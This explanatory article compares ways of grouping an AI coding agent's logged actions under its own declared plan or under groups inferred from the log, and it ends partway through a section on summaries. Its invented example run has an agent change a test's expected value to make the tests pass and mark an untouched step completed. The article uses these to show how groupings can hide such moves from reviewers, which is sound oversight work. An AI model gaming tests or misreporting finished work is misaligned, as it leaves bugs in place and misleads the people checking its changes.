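# Showing what an AI agent did: the agent's own plan versus groups inferred from its log

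## Agent logs, agent plans and why actions are grouped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button. The model picks each action after receiving the result of the previous one. A single request can lead to dozens or hundreds of actions. Few people will read them all, so an interface that displays the work has to sort them into a few named groups.

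Agents often announce the steps they intend to take, and an interface can group each action under one of those steps, which produces a *declared grouping*. A separate process (a set of rules or a second model) can instead divide up the record of actions, which produces an *inferred grouping*. Both can mislead a reader, but in different ways that depend on how the agent runs and which parts of the record it wrote.

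### Agents, tool calls and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that it becomes an agent through tool calling. A developer gives the model descriptions of some tools, and the model can write text in a set format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A program outside the model reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result. Each tool call is one *action*.

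People now mostly use the word "agent" for systems in which the model decides which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand, the system is a workflow. The programmer of a workflow can write the names of its stages into the interface in advance, but nobody knows an agent's sequence of actions until the agent has produced it.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a complete agent loop in 18 lines of code. The program sends the model the user's request and everything that has happened so far. If the model replies with a tool call, the program runs the tool, stores the call and its output, and repeats the loop. If the model replies with a final answer, the program shows it to the user and the loop ends. A cap on the number of rounds stops a run that would otherwise go on forever.

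The *scaffold* is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, records them and shows them to the user. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) counts the control loop, tool definitions, state management and the strategy for choosing what text the model receives as parts of it. Many authors call the same software a "harness", and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. But according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the run, such as the standing instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that executes the run. The paper adds that this division breaks down in practice because the running software keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents.

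Scaffolds change faster than models do. An update can change which tools an agent has and how its loop ends without changing the model, so two runs of the same model can produce quite different logs.

### The records a run leaves

A run, or session, lasts from the user's request to the agent's final answer. The record that matters most for checking anything else is the *action log*, which *AgentLens* (2026) defines as a sequence of tool calls paired with the environment's responses. The scaffold writes each entry as it runs the call. The agent chooses the calls, and so has a great deal of influence over what the log contains, but it does not compose the log. (*Inference after coding agents* uses "trace or log" more broadly, for all the messages of a run as well as its tool calls. The narrower sense is more useful here because it keeps the agent's own writing out.)

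OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface that connects the company's coding agent, Codex, to code editors and other programs, and lists what such entries contain. An entry for a command has the command itself, the folder it ran in, its status, output and duration, and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. An entry for a file edit has the file's path, the kind of change and the changed lines. Neither has a field for the reason behind the action, so a reader can learn from the log that a file changed at a certain moment but may have to guess why.

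The agent writes the other records, and these do contain reasons. The *declared plan* is the set of steps the agent says it will take. *Commentary* is what it writes between actions about what it is doing, and the *self-report* is its closing message about what it did. Codex keeps these records apart from one another and from the log. It can tag an agent's message as commentary or as a final answer, and it sends the plan separately, as a list of steps, each with a status.

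An agent can declare its plan in ordinary prose ("I'll look at the export code first, then write a test"), in which case a person or program has to identify the steps. It can also declare its plan as a structured task list. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs that display them, sets a format for such lists. Every step carries a short text saying what the agent will do, a status (pending, in progress, completed or cancelled) and a priority. Agents may add, remove or reword entries during the run as they learn more, and each update replaces the whole list.

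The agent also sets the status marks. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent is meant to create each item as pending, set it to in progress when it starts the work, and mark it completed when the task finishes successfully. The agent changes a mark by calling a tool, and the call appears in the log, which blurs the line between log and plan a little. The log entry is good evidence that the agent changed the mark at a particular point in the run, but it isn't evidence about the work itself.

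Some runs have no task list. Claude Code may skip one for short requests, and Anthropic now provides the task-list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, reasoning that newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Developers can switch the list back on. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.152.0* that Codex's planning tool has also been off by default since that version. Developers building an interface around structured plans therefore have to request them or rely on whatever steps the agent mentions in prose.

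### Declared plans and instructed plans

A plan can also be an *instructed plan*, a set of steps that a developer or user gives to the agent. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one. Several scaffolds for repairing software, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, put a version of it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every run. The steps are to navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a failing test, patch the code and validate the patch. The developer writes these four steps in advance, and they are the same for every bug. The scaffold does not enforce them. The model chooses each action based on its context at that point, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents accumulate.

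An agent writes a declared plan during the run, for a single task. Declared and instructed plans look alike on a screen, but a mismatch with the log means something different in each case. An agent that skips an instructed step has departed from what somebody asked of it, which can be a lapse or a sensible adjustment. Liu and colleagues observed agents overriding the standard plan according to the difficulty of the problem. An agent that skips a step it declared itself has departed from its own forecast. It may still have followed every instruction, but the plan gave the reader a wrong expectation. Measurements of how well agents obey instructed plans therefore do not directly show how well declared plans describe the work.

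A plan's wording is a poor guide to whether the agent was instructed to follow it or declared it itself. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the system prompt, the agents fell back on routines acquired in training, which overlapped with the standard four steps to varying degrees. An agent with no instructed plan could easily declare a very similar one. Some plans are both instructed and declared. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude creates a task list on several occasions, including when the user provides a list of tasks. The user then supplies the steps and the agent supplies the marks beside them, so a reader can take the wording as the user's request and should treat only the marks as the agent's account.

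### What a grouping consists of

Grouping an agent's actions is useful because its log can be long and its own report short. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found a median of 59 actions per session and four claims per self-report in a corpus of real coding sessions. Someone who reads only the report can't tell which actions the claims rest on. Groups give the reader a short list of headings, each of which can be opened to see the actions under it.

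A grouping has *boundaries*, the points where one group ends and the next begins. Each group has a *label*, which names it, and a *status*, which shows whether its work is finished or whether it succeeded.

*Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software by clicking and typing, stores its groups in nearly this form. Each group covers one or more consecutive actions that serve a single purpose, such as opening a search bar and submitting a query. Its record holds the screenshots at the group's start and end, a sentence on its intent, short descriptions of what changed on the screen and of the agent's approach, and a success mark of yes, no or uncertain. A language model divides the full sequence of actions into groups, and a language model acting as judge assigns the success mark.

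In Codex and the Agent Client Protocol, each entry in a declared plan has a label (the description of the step) and a status, but no boundaries, because no field lists the actions that carry out the step. Codex's log entries for commands and file edits have no field for the step either. Turning a plan into a grouping therefore requires a way to assign actions to steps.

Who sets the boundaries between groups of actions and who labels the groups are separate questions, though discussions of agent displays often treat them as one. *Act2Intention* (2026) separates the two steps, although its log records a person using a phone rather than an agent. A model first describes each action in words, then finds where one intention ends and another begins, and only then interprets each segment. Given five actions (opening a map, tapping the search bar, searching for a restaurant, opening a ride app,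 booking a taxi), it may cut after the third. The model could place that cut correctly and still misname the first segment, or it could name a segment well despite including one action too many.

The same separation applies to agents, and an interface can take its labels and boundaries from different sources. It might use the agent's declared steps as labels and have a second model decide which actions belong under each. The display then looks like the agent's own account of its work, although the agent didn't assign the actions to the steps. Another interface might start a new group whenever the agent moves its in-progress mark and ask a second model to name the actions inside. A grouping is declared if the agent supplies the labels, whatever supplies the boundaries, and inferred if the agent supplies neither.

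The source of the status matters too. A tick may be the agent's own mark, another model's judgement, or a value the interface took from the log, such as the exit code of the last command. All three can look identical on the screen.

### An invented example

The following run is invented, and small enough to follow action by action. A user asks an agent: "Fix the date bug in the billing export." The export is a file of invoices that a company's software produces, and some of the dates in it come out wrong. The user gives no steps. The agent declares this plan:

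1. Find the bug.
2. Write a failing test.
3. Fix the parser.
4. Run the tests.

The parser is the code that converts a date from text into a form the software can use. The failing test in step 2 is a small program that fails until the bug is fixed, then passes. The plan resembles the standard repair routine that Liu and colleagues describe, but it is a declared plan because the agent wrote it for this request.

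The action log has 12 entries:

1. Search for the parser.
2. Read the export file.
3. Read the date module, the file of code that handles dates.
4. Edit the date module.
5. Run the tests, which fail because a package is missing.
6. Edit the dependency list, which names the outside packages the project needs.
7. Install packages.
8. Run the tests; two fail.
9. Edit the date module.
10. Change the expected value in an existing test, that is, the answer which the test treats as correct.
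11. Run the tests; all pass.
12. Commit, which saves the changes to the project's history.

The agent also updates the status of the steps in its plan. The log's numbering leaves out these updates, although in some scaffolds each would be a separate tool call. The agent marks step 1 in progress before action 1, step 3 before action 4, and step 4 before action 5. It never marks step 2 in progress, but at the end of the run it marks all four steps completed.

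## Grouping by the steps the agent announces

A declared grouping begins when the agent writes a list of steps, usually early in a run. The agent marks the first step as in progress, takes the actions it judges necessary, marks the step completed and starts the next. The interface receives the status changes and actions as they happen, turns each step into a heading and files every action under a heading.

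A record like Codex's doesn't link actions to steps, so the interface needs a *binding rule* that decides which declared step each action belongs to. The rule can bind actions by time, by dispatch or by tag.

### Binding by time, by dispatch and by tag

Binding by time assigns each of the agent's actions to the step in progress when it happens. The interface needs only the order of events, so a developer can add the rule to almost any scaffold with a task list, and the groups fill up live as the agent works.

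The rule depends on the agent changing its marks at the right moments, and the agent's instructions do not always help. Docs.rs' *agcodex-core 0.1.0*, the source code of a program derived from Codex, contains an instruction to mark each step completed before moving on, but it also allows an agent that finishes the whole plan in a single pass to mark every step completed at the end. If the first step had been in progress all along, binding by time would put all of the work under it and leave the other headings empty. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt with an instruction to send task-list updates in parallel with other actions where possible, which creates a smaller problem. When the model sends a status change and a file edit in the same batch, their order doesn't show which step the edit belongs to.

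Under binding by dispatch, the scaffold keeps the plan and hands the agent one step at a time. Each action is grouped under the step the scaffold handed out most recently, so the grouping doesn't depend on the agent's timing. The scaffold has to control the run and needs some way to decide when a step is over. The grouping shows which instruction the agent was working under, but the action may be unrelated to that instruction. An agent told to "run the tests" can still edit a file that has nothing to do with testing, and the edit will appear under that heading. Some scaffolds also block actions outside the current step.

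Under binding by tag, the agent names the step each time it acts, for example by putting the step's number in an extra field of the tool call. This suits an agent that returns to an earlier step or works on two steps in one batch. However, the agent has to tag every action, perhaps hundreds of times, and the interface still needs a place for untagged actions. The boundaries between steps also become the agent's own claims, like the labels, whereas under dispatch the scaffold keeps its own record of what it handed out.

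### Dispatch in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files on a user's behalf. A lead model, the Orchestrator, writes the plan and directs several specialised agents, including WebSurfer, which operates a browser, and Coder, which writes and runs programs. The prototype ties each action to the plan step for which the Orchestrator dispatched it.

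Each plan step has an agent's name, a title and some details. For a request to make a spreadsheet of the latest papers on a topic, the first step assigns the search to WebSurfer and the second assigns the file to Coder. The steps are in ordinary language because the designers judged that users would find a program harder to understand, though it would be more flexible. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator write a new plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts a plan.

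After that, the Orchestrator keeps a counter of the current step. In each round it writes a "progress ledger", which records whether the plan needs changing, whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and what it should do. If the plan needs changing, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and asks the user to approve it. If the step is complete, the counter goes up by one. The Orchestrator then sends the instruction to the chosen agent. One instruction can lead to several actions, because WebSurfer can take many browser actions per request and Coder can rewrite failing code up to three times.

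Each plan step appears on screen as a banner containing its actions. The banner folds up when the step is complete, and a progress bar counts the finished steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used this interface for user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They describe how a folded banner shows a summary of its group and how icons beside the actions open the matching screenshots, so a reader can go from a heading to what was on the page at the time.

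The boundaries in this design still rest on a model's judgement. In Mozannar and colleagues' pseudocode, a single ledger both marks a step complete and supplies the next instruction. If the Orchestrator marks a search complete too early, any remaining searches will appear under the next heading. The labels come from a model that doesn't take the actions itself, and also from the user if the user edited the plan, which makes any step the user rewrote an instructed step.

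### Task lists in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code and Codex, the agent maintains the task list. Claude Code sends each new task or status change to an application as a tool call in a stream of messages, and Anthropic provides sample code for two displays that read these calls. One prints a line for each new task and status change. The other keeps a running count of completed and in-progress tasks and shows the label of each active one. Neither groups the agent's other actions by task, so a developer who wants groups has to add a rule for assigning actions to tasks. The obvious rule is to assign them by time, because the status changes are already in the stream.

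The developer then runs into some practical difficulties:

- Claude Code gives each task an ID, but the ID comes back in the result of the creation call and is absent from the call itself. A display that reads only the calls can't tell which heading a later status change refers to.
- The model sometimes writes a field name slightly wrong, such as "id" for "taskId". Claude Code repairs the name before running the call, but the stream keeps the original. A display that looks only for the correct name will miss the status change and file the actions that follow under the wrong step.
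- The agent can delete a task it no longer needs. If the display deletes the heading too, the actions under it lose their place.
- The sample summary allows for more than one active task, and binding by time has no answer when two steps are in progress at once.

Codex's planning tool, `update_plan`, is simpler. In a copy of its definition on Docs.rs, it takes an optional explanation and a list of items, each with a step's text and status. At most one step may be in progress at a time, so steps can't overlap. *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the change that added the tool to Codex, includes a stricter instruction to keep exactly one step in progress until everything is done. If the agent obeys that instruction, every action after the first plan update belongs to a step. If it follows only the tool's limit, it may work for a while with no step in progress, and the interface needs somewhere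 to put those actions.

The items also have no IDs, so if the agent rewords "Fix the parser" as "Fix date parsing" in its next update, the interface has to determine whether this is the same step or a new one before it can group the earlier actions.

### The example, grouped by time

In the billing-export run, the agent marked steps 1, 3 and 4 in progress but never step 2. Binding by time gives this result:

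| Declared step | Final mark | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the bug | Completed | 1–3: search for the parser, read the export file, read the date module |
| 2. Write a failing test | Completed | None |
| 3. Fix the parser | Completed | 4: edit the date module |
| 4. Run the tests | Completed | 5–12: run the tests, edit the dependency list, install packages, run the tests, edit the date module, change the expected value in an existing test, run the tests, commit |

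Step 1 describes the first three actions fairly, and step 3 describes the fourth. Step 2 is ticked but has no actions under it. Step 4, "Run the tests", contains eight of the twelve actions, but only three of them run any tests. Editing the dependency list and installing packages arguably belong there, since the tests could not run without the missing package. The second edit to the date module is more work on the parser, and it appears under step 4 only because the agent never marked step 3 as in progress again. A reviewer would most want to see the change to the existing test, because a test with a new expected answer can pass while the bug remains. That change is the sixth item under step 4, and the heading gives the reviewer no reason to open it.

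A different binding rule would change the display but wouldn't remove all of these problems. With tags, the agent could put the second edit under step 3, where it belongs. It could also put the altered test under "Write a failing test", and a reader who didn't open the group might accept that. With dispatch, the scaffold would have assigned step 2 separately, so the agent would have written a test unless the step was accepted with no work in it. The agent would still have discovered the missing package during step 4.

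### Which text counts as the plan

The example has a single list of steps. In a real run, several texts may have some claim to be the plan.

Codex can state its steps in several places. In Plan mode, as OpenAI describes it, Codex gathers context, asks the user questions and builds a plan before it starts the implementation. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends a longer design document, which it calls an execution plan, for complex features. The `update_plan` list is a third place, and the agent's commentary may contain more steps.

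These texts can come to disagree within one run. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, explains that the Plan mode text comes from an ordinary model reply and that the planning tool keeps it current during the work. If the tool is off, the interface keeps showing the plan the user approved and records no completed steps, so actions can't be bound to steps by time. Vaughan also describes developers who connect Codex to an outside task tracker such as Jira. The model sometimes updates its own list, sometimes the tracker and sometimes both, so the two end up in different states.

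In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's corpus of 5,851 coding sessions, only 1,211, about one in five, contain a structured task list. By that count, an interface that took its headings from these lists would have had none for about four sessions in five. The count covers two Claude Code tools, TaskCreate and TaskUpdate, so it may miss lists that agents kept in other ways, for example with `update_plan` or with TodoWrite, another Claude Code tool.

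To recover plans from prose, the researchers first selected passages from before the end of the work that contained planning language such as "I'll" or "let me", along with the model's visible reasoning. A language model then listed the actions the agent said it would take. It found such actions in only 27.4% of the passages, so phrases like these are a poor guide by themselves. The researchers obtained 28,260 planned steps from the prose and 16,946 from the structured lists.

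In 535 sessions the agent left both kinds of plan, and the two agreed at an F1 of 0.275 on average. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 for how well two sets match. It combines precision, the share of items in the first set that also appear in the second, and recall, the share of items in the second that also appear in the first:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of matching items divided by the combined length of the two lists. Two ten-step plans with three steps in common would score 0.3, slightly more than the average session. The standard deviation was 0.228, nearly as large as the average, so agreement varied a great deal between sessions.

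Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich attribute the low agreement to differences in how far ahead the plans look and how detailed they are. An agent typically writes its task list early and divides the work in the terms of the user's request. Prose plans tend to come later, after the agent has read some code, and describe the next few steps in terms of that code. In the billing example, the list includes "Fix the parser". After reading the date module, the same agent might write that it will swap the day and the month in one function and then check its two callers. Both descriptions are accurate, but they hardly overlap.

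A difference in the level of detail can therefore produce a low score by itself. Suppose a task list has one item, the prose has five steps that together carry it out, and the scoring lets the item match only one of them. F1 is then 2 × 1 / 6, or 0.33, although the plans don't conflict. The figure of 0.275 is better evidence that the task list and the prose are not interchangeable than that agents contradict themselves.

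An interface that takes its headings from the agent's task list gets a few broad ones that may cover the whole request. Headings from the agent's prose are closer to the actions but cover only the next stretch of work. The researchers pooled the two sources because either one alone would have captured only long-range or only short-range plans. Even with both, the median session in the study had six planned steps for 59 actions, or about ten actions per heading. The researchers conclude that the plan is useful as a lens on the log, "but not as a checklist".

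### The case for declared grouping

The argument for using the agent's own steps as headings has three premises:

1. The agent has information about its aims that the log lacks.
2. The plan exists before the actions, so a user can approve it or stop the run.
3. The interface doesn't need a second model to make the groups.

The log doesn't record why the agent acted, so the obvious place to look for its aims is the agent itself. There is also some reason to expect the agent to mark the steps in its plan accurately, because the plan can help the agent as well as the reader. When a Codex run grows too long, the scaffold compresses the earlier conversation, and Vaughan explains that the plan then carries forward a short record of what the agent has finished and what remains. Without that record, the agent may repeat steps.

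But an agent can have information about an aim without putting it in the plan. The agent in the example may have changed the test's expected value because it found that the old one was wrong, or only because it wanted the test to pass. The heading "Run the tests" doesn't show which, because the agent wrote it before the question arose. Developers also influence which aims reach the list. OpenAI's recommended prompt tells the model to skip the planning tool for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, and to leave tests and broad refactoring out of the plan unless it will do them immediately. These instructions are sensible, but they mean that the plan lists only some of what the agent might do. The steps it does list may or may not truthfully reflect what guided the work.

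Users can review the steps an agent announces before it starts work, when there is no log yet from which to infer groups. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop charger. The agent proposes to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one and corrects the plan with a single edit before the agent starts. They also expect early review to expose misunderstandings of vague requests and to make the agent's later work easier to monitor. They present these benefits of planning together as hypotheses.

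However, agents don't always wait for the user to approve a plan. The original instructions for `update_plan` told the agent to stop and ask only if it genuinely needed the user's feedback on a change, so a user had to be watching to object. When an agent does wait, the user approves a description of actions it hasn't taken yet. In the billing example, a user could approve all four steps without knowing that "Run the tests" would come to include rewriting a test and making a commit.

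Magentic-UI uses a separate guard, rather than the accepted plan, to catch such things by checking proposed actions before they run. Developers classify each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and a model decides whether possibly irreversible ones, such as clicking a button, need approval too. Taking part in planning may also not help users place appropriate trust in the agent, as He and colleagues found in work cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

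Approving plans can also become tedious. In *Adjusting Codex plan mode*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex rewrites the whole plan after a request for one small change, so the user has to review all of it again. This is one person's experience, but people who get a rewritten plan after each correction may well stop reading closely.

The third premise, that no second model is necessary, is true of a structured list whose steps are matched to actions by time. A short program can sort the actions into steps, and only a mistake in the agent's own marks can put an action in the wrong group. The premise is not true of Magentic-UI, where the Orchestrator writes a ledger every round to decide where one step ends, or of plans in prose, which need something to extract the steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked their extraction model by hand on 50 passages. Of the 171 steps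 it listed, 33 were not in the text, a precision of 0.807. Typically, the model had inferred an intention from the description of a fix, or listed steps from a plan that the agent was describing rather than proposing. If an interface used such a model, about one in five of the steps it showed as the agent's own plan would be steps the agent never announced.

A structured list needs no extraction, but it has drawbacks. According to Vaughan, Codex's planning tool added guidance to six different prompts, taking up space that could otherwise hold code, and nobody reads its calls in automated runs. OpenAI's guide warns developers to remove prompts that ask the model to announce an upfront plan or give status updates, because these can make it stop before the work is complete. This warning applies to messages to the user, and the guide still recommends `update_plan` for keeping a list. Now that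 Codex leaves the tool off by default, Vaughan advises teams to check anything that depends on structured plans, since the model may stop updating them without any error message. A display that groups actions under those steps would then have no headings and no explanation for their absence.

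## Grouping inferred from the log

When an agent keeps no task list, the scaffold still records its actions, so an interface can build groups from the log. Either a set of rules or a language model can do the grouping, using the log alone or the log and the agent's commentary.

### Counts and phases

The simplest label is a count. LangChain documents a function, *summarize_tool_group*, that takes the names of the tools in a sequence of calls and returns a line such as "Read 2 files, ran 1 shell command". For actions 5 to 8 of the billing-export run, it would return something like "Ran 3 shell commands, edited 1 file". This is accurate, but the function receives no file names or results, so a reader can't tell that two of the commands were test runs or that both failed. The label can't misstate the agent's purpose, though, because it doesn't include one.

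Rules can produce more useful labels if someone defines a set of phases beforehand. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that repair software. Its system, Graphectory, turns a run into a graph whose nodes are the agent's distinct actions. It labels each action as localization (finding the fault), patching (changing the code to fix it), validation (checking the fix) or general (everything else). A companion notation, Langutory, writes the run as a string of letters. For example, L₅P₅LPV means five localization actions, five patching actions, and then one each of localization, patching and validation.

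To build the mapping, two of the researchers and a language model, GPT-5, independently assigned each kind of action to one or more phases, and the two people settled any disagreements. They found that many tools fit more than one phase. An agent may run `pytest`, a program that executes tests, to track down a bug or to check that a fix worked. For these tools, a program can determine the phase from the log by checking whether the action touches a test file and whether the agent has already patched anything.

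| Action | Before any patch | After a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Create or edit any other file | Patching | Patching |
| Search or read a test file | Localization | Validation |
| Search or read any other file | Localization | Localization |
| Run `python` or `pytest` | Localization | Validation |
| Any other action with no phase of its own | General | General |

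Graphectory first splits compound commands into their parts, because an agent can edit a file and run the tests in one line. It also checks for redirection, which can make a command that normally reads a file write to one, and treats such a command as an edit.

*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows these phases as colours. The tool merges repeated actions into one node, so a node can have two colours if the agent ran the same command before and after its patch. Each node still links to the full record. Across 3,973 runs, the raw records averaged 35,664 lines and the graphs about 35 nodes.

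In the billing example, the rules put actions 1 to 3 under localization. Action 4, the first edit to the date module, is patching, and action 5, a test run, is validation. Action 6, the edit to the dependency list, is patching because the list is not a test file, although the agent was repairing its environment and not the parser. Action 7, the installation, is general, assuming the mapping has no entry for the installer. Action 8, the next test run, is validation, action 9, the second edit to the date module, is patching, and actions 10 and 11 are both validation. The commit is general. Without the general actions, the string is L₃PVPVPV₂.

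In action 10, the agent changes a test's expected value. The rules label this validation because the agent edits a test file after a patch. That makes sense when an agent writes a stricter test to check its fix, but an agent that alters a test to make it pass gets the same label.

For *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues revised the mapping to match the standard four-step repair plan. Inspecting files and directories counts as navigation, and editing application code counts as patching. Creating or running a newly written test counts as reproduction before the first edit to application code and as validation after patching. Running the project's existing tests counts as regression testing, which is not part of the standard plan. Probing the environment and checking dependencies count as general. An agent may also write and immediately run a short piece of Python, so the mapping program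 parses such code for signs of a test, such as assertions or imports of testing libraries.

The agent in the billing example never wrote a new test, so under these rules its three test runs are regression tests and nothing it did counts as validation. Under the earlier rules, the same three runs are validation. Both mappings are consistent with the log, but they define "validation" differently, and a reader who sees only the heading "Validation" can't tell which definition was used.

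The phases are also specific to one kind of work. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that their viewer relies on domain-specific rules, though they designed it so that developers can add others. Such rules would be harder to write for an agent that books travel in a browser. It does nearly everything by clicking and typing, so the type of action shows very little about the phase.

### Agreement with human labellers

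Liu and colleagues tested the four-phase mapping by having two of the researchers label 320 actions without seeing the program's labels. They then measured agreement among all three sets of labels with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of labellers who chose the same label for an action, averaged over all the actions. Chance agreement is the share of pairs that would be expected to match if everyone assigned labels at random in their overall proportions. It equals the sum of the squares of those proportions. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance.

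The kappa for the three labellers was 0.99. The sample held the first action in each of the four phases from 20 runs by each of four models, so each phase made up about a quarter of it and chance agreement was about 0.25. A kappa of 0.99 therefore means that about 99% of the pairs of labels matched. Allowing for rounding, a single labeller probably differed from the other two on each of two to five of the 320 actions.

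Agreement was very high, but the sample was easy. The purpose of the first edit to application code in a run is usually clear, whereas a later edit may repair something else. The sample also excluded every action labeled general in the mapping, so it couldn't reveal work that had been wrongly left out of the plan. In the billing example, the sampling method would pick the first search and the first edit to the date module, but skip the dependency edit, the installation, the altered test and the commit, which readers are most likely to misunderstand.

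The sampled runs may also have been unusually tidy. Eighty runs yield 320 actions only if every run contains all four phases, yet one of the models, GPT-5 mini, usually skipped the reproduction phase. The figure is good evidence that a program can recognise standard steps when they occur, but little evidence of how well it handles odd or unplanned actions.

### Boundaries chosen by a language model

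A language model can divide a run into phases without a prepared list, so it can handle work for which nobody has written rules. Researchers have done this mainly to produce training data or memories for agents, but an interface for people could use similar instructions.

In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents by giving them credit for completed stretches of work. They had GPT-4o divide runs from two household simulators and a simulated web shop into segments. They prompted it to start a new segment when the agent's intention, sub-goal or strategy clearly changed, or after a significant event such as finding the object it was looking for. GPT-4o explained each boundary in a sentence or two, then returned ranges of consecutive turns, such as turns 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7.

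*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter prompt to turn recorded runs into training examples. GPT-5.6-sol divides each run into segments and gives a start, an end and a sub-goal for each. The segments must "cover every action exactly once consecutively", including mistakes, loops and actions that had no effect.

A program can easily check this coverage constraint. The first segment must begin at the first action, each later segment must begin immediately after the previous one ends, and the last must end at the final action. The check catches a model that drops an awkward action or lists one twice, so the reader knows that every action is under some heading. A free-prose summary can't be checked this way, because a missing action leaves no gap in the text.

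Because each group must be a consecutive segment, the grouper also can't put interleaved work in its own group. In the billing example, the agent edits the date module in actions 4 and 9 and repairs its environment in between. A person might want one group called "Fix the parser" containing both edits, but the grouper has to show two separate fixes or one large group that includes the environment repair. The same problem arises when an agent starts a long test run, updates the documentation while it waits, and then returns to the tests. Binding by tag would let the agent return to an earlier heading, and phase rules allow a phase to recur.

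Dividing the log into consecutive segments also means that an action that belongs to no group is placed with its neighbours. Li and colleagues' prompt partly addresses this by asking the model to list any actions in each segment that depart from the segment's sub-goal, which an interface could mark as exceptions. However, the model infers the sub-goal itself, so a wrong one could make ordinary actions look like departures.

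The number of groups depends partly on the prompt. Lu and colleagues tell the model to prefer more segments with fewer turns, and to return at least four for household runs and three for shopping runs whenever possible. GPT-4o still classified 89.3% of the shopping runs as needing no segmentation, compared with 11.5% and 16.9% of the runs in the two household simulators. The researchers attribute this to the shopping runs being so short, at most ten turns, that most single turns already match a sub-goal.

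Passing the coverage check doesn't mean the boundaries are in sensible places. Lu and colleagues print several of GPT-4o's divisions, and these show how arbitrary a cut can be:

- In one run the agent takes an apple from a bin and then walks to the sink to wash it. GPT-4o puts the walk under "Acquiring the apple".
- In another run the agent picks up a bar of soap and also walks to the sink to wash it. This time GPT-4o puts the walk with the washing.
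- In a third run the agent takes a pot from the stove in turn 3 and cools it in the fridge in turn 5. GPT-4o gives turns 4 to 6 the label "Picking up and cooling the pot with the fridge", although the agent picked up the pot in the previous segment.

All of these would pass the check. The first two are reasonable though inconsistent, but the third would mislead a reader who opened the group to find out where the pot came from.

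### The example, divided from its log

The following table shows two ways to divide the billing-export run. Both use consecutive segments that cover all 12 actions.

| Actions | Finer division | Coarser division |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: search for the parser, read the export file, read the date module | Locate the bug | Find the bug |
| 4: edit the date module | First fix | Make the tests pass |
| 5–7: run the tests, edit the dependency list, install packages | Repair the environment | Make the tests pass |
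| 8–9: run the tests, edit the date module | Second fix | Make the tests pass |
| 10–11: change the expected value in an existing test, run the tests | Change the test's expected value and re-run | Make the tests pass |
| 12: commit | Commit | Save the changes |

Even the finer division involves choices. Action 5 is a test run that fails because a package is missing. The table puts it with the environment repair because its result explains the next two actions, but it could equally well go with the first fix, as an attempt to check it. Action 8 opens the second fix in the table because two tests fail, but it could instead close the environment repair, since it shows that the tests can now run.

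The coarser division is equally defensible, since actions 4 to 11 all led to passing tests and three headings are quicker to read than six. But the heading "Make the tests pass" covers both correcting the parser and changing the answer a test expects, so the altered test is as hard to notice as it was under the declared step "Run the tests". A grouping inferred from the log can hide the same action as a declared grouping if its groups are too large.

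Both divisions fit the log, so the choice depends on what the reader needs to do. Someone waiting for the agent to finish may prefer three groups, while someone deciding whether to accept the changes needs the altered test under its own heading. A developer can build that preference into the grouper, for example by making it start a new group whenever the agent changes a test, a permission or anything else that determines whether the work counts as correct.

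There is some evidence that groups of intermediate size are useful to agents. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* tested different ways of storing past runs as a memory for a phone-operating agent on 13 tasks. The agent succeeded in 34.2% of attempts without a memory, 38.5% with a memory of single actions, 36.8% with whole tasks and 45.3% with sub-goals. The sub-goal result depended on linking the sub-goals in a graph. With an unlinked collection of sub-goals, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts, which is worse than with no memory. These results can't settle how large the groups should be for a person reviewing changes, who needs different things from an agent looking for steps to reuse.

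### Summaries in current coding agents

The coding agents Qwen Code and Claude Code each have a second model write short labels for tool calls. Qwen's *Tool-Use Summary Design* describes the feature in Qwen Code and compares it with Claude Code's version, which uses Anthropic's small model, Haiku. HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.ToolUseSummaryMessage*, part of the documentation for a software library that works with Claude Code, describes the resulting message. It contains a summary, such as "Read 3 files and edited 1 file", and the IDs of the tool calls it covers. An interface can use these IDs to place the calls under the summary without needing a rule to match them.

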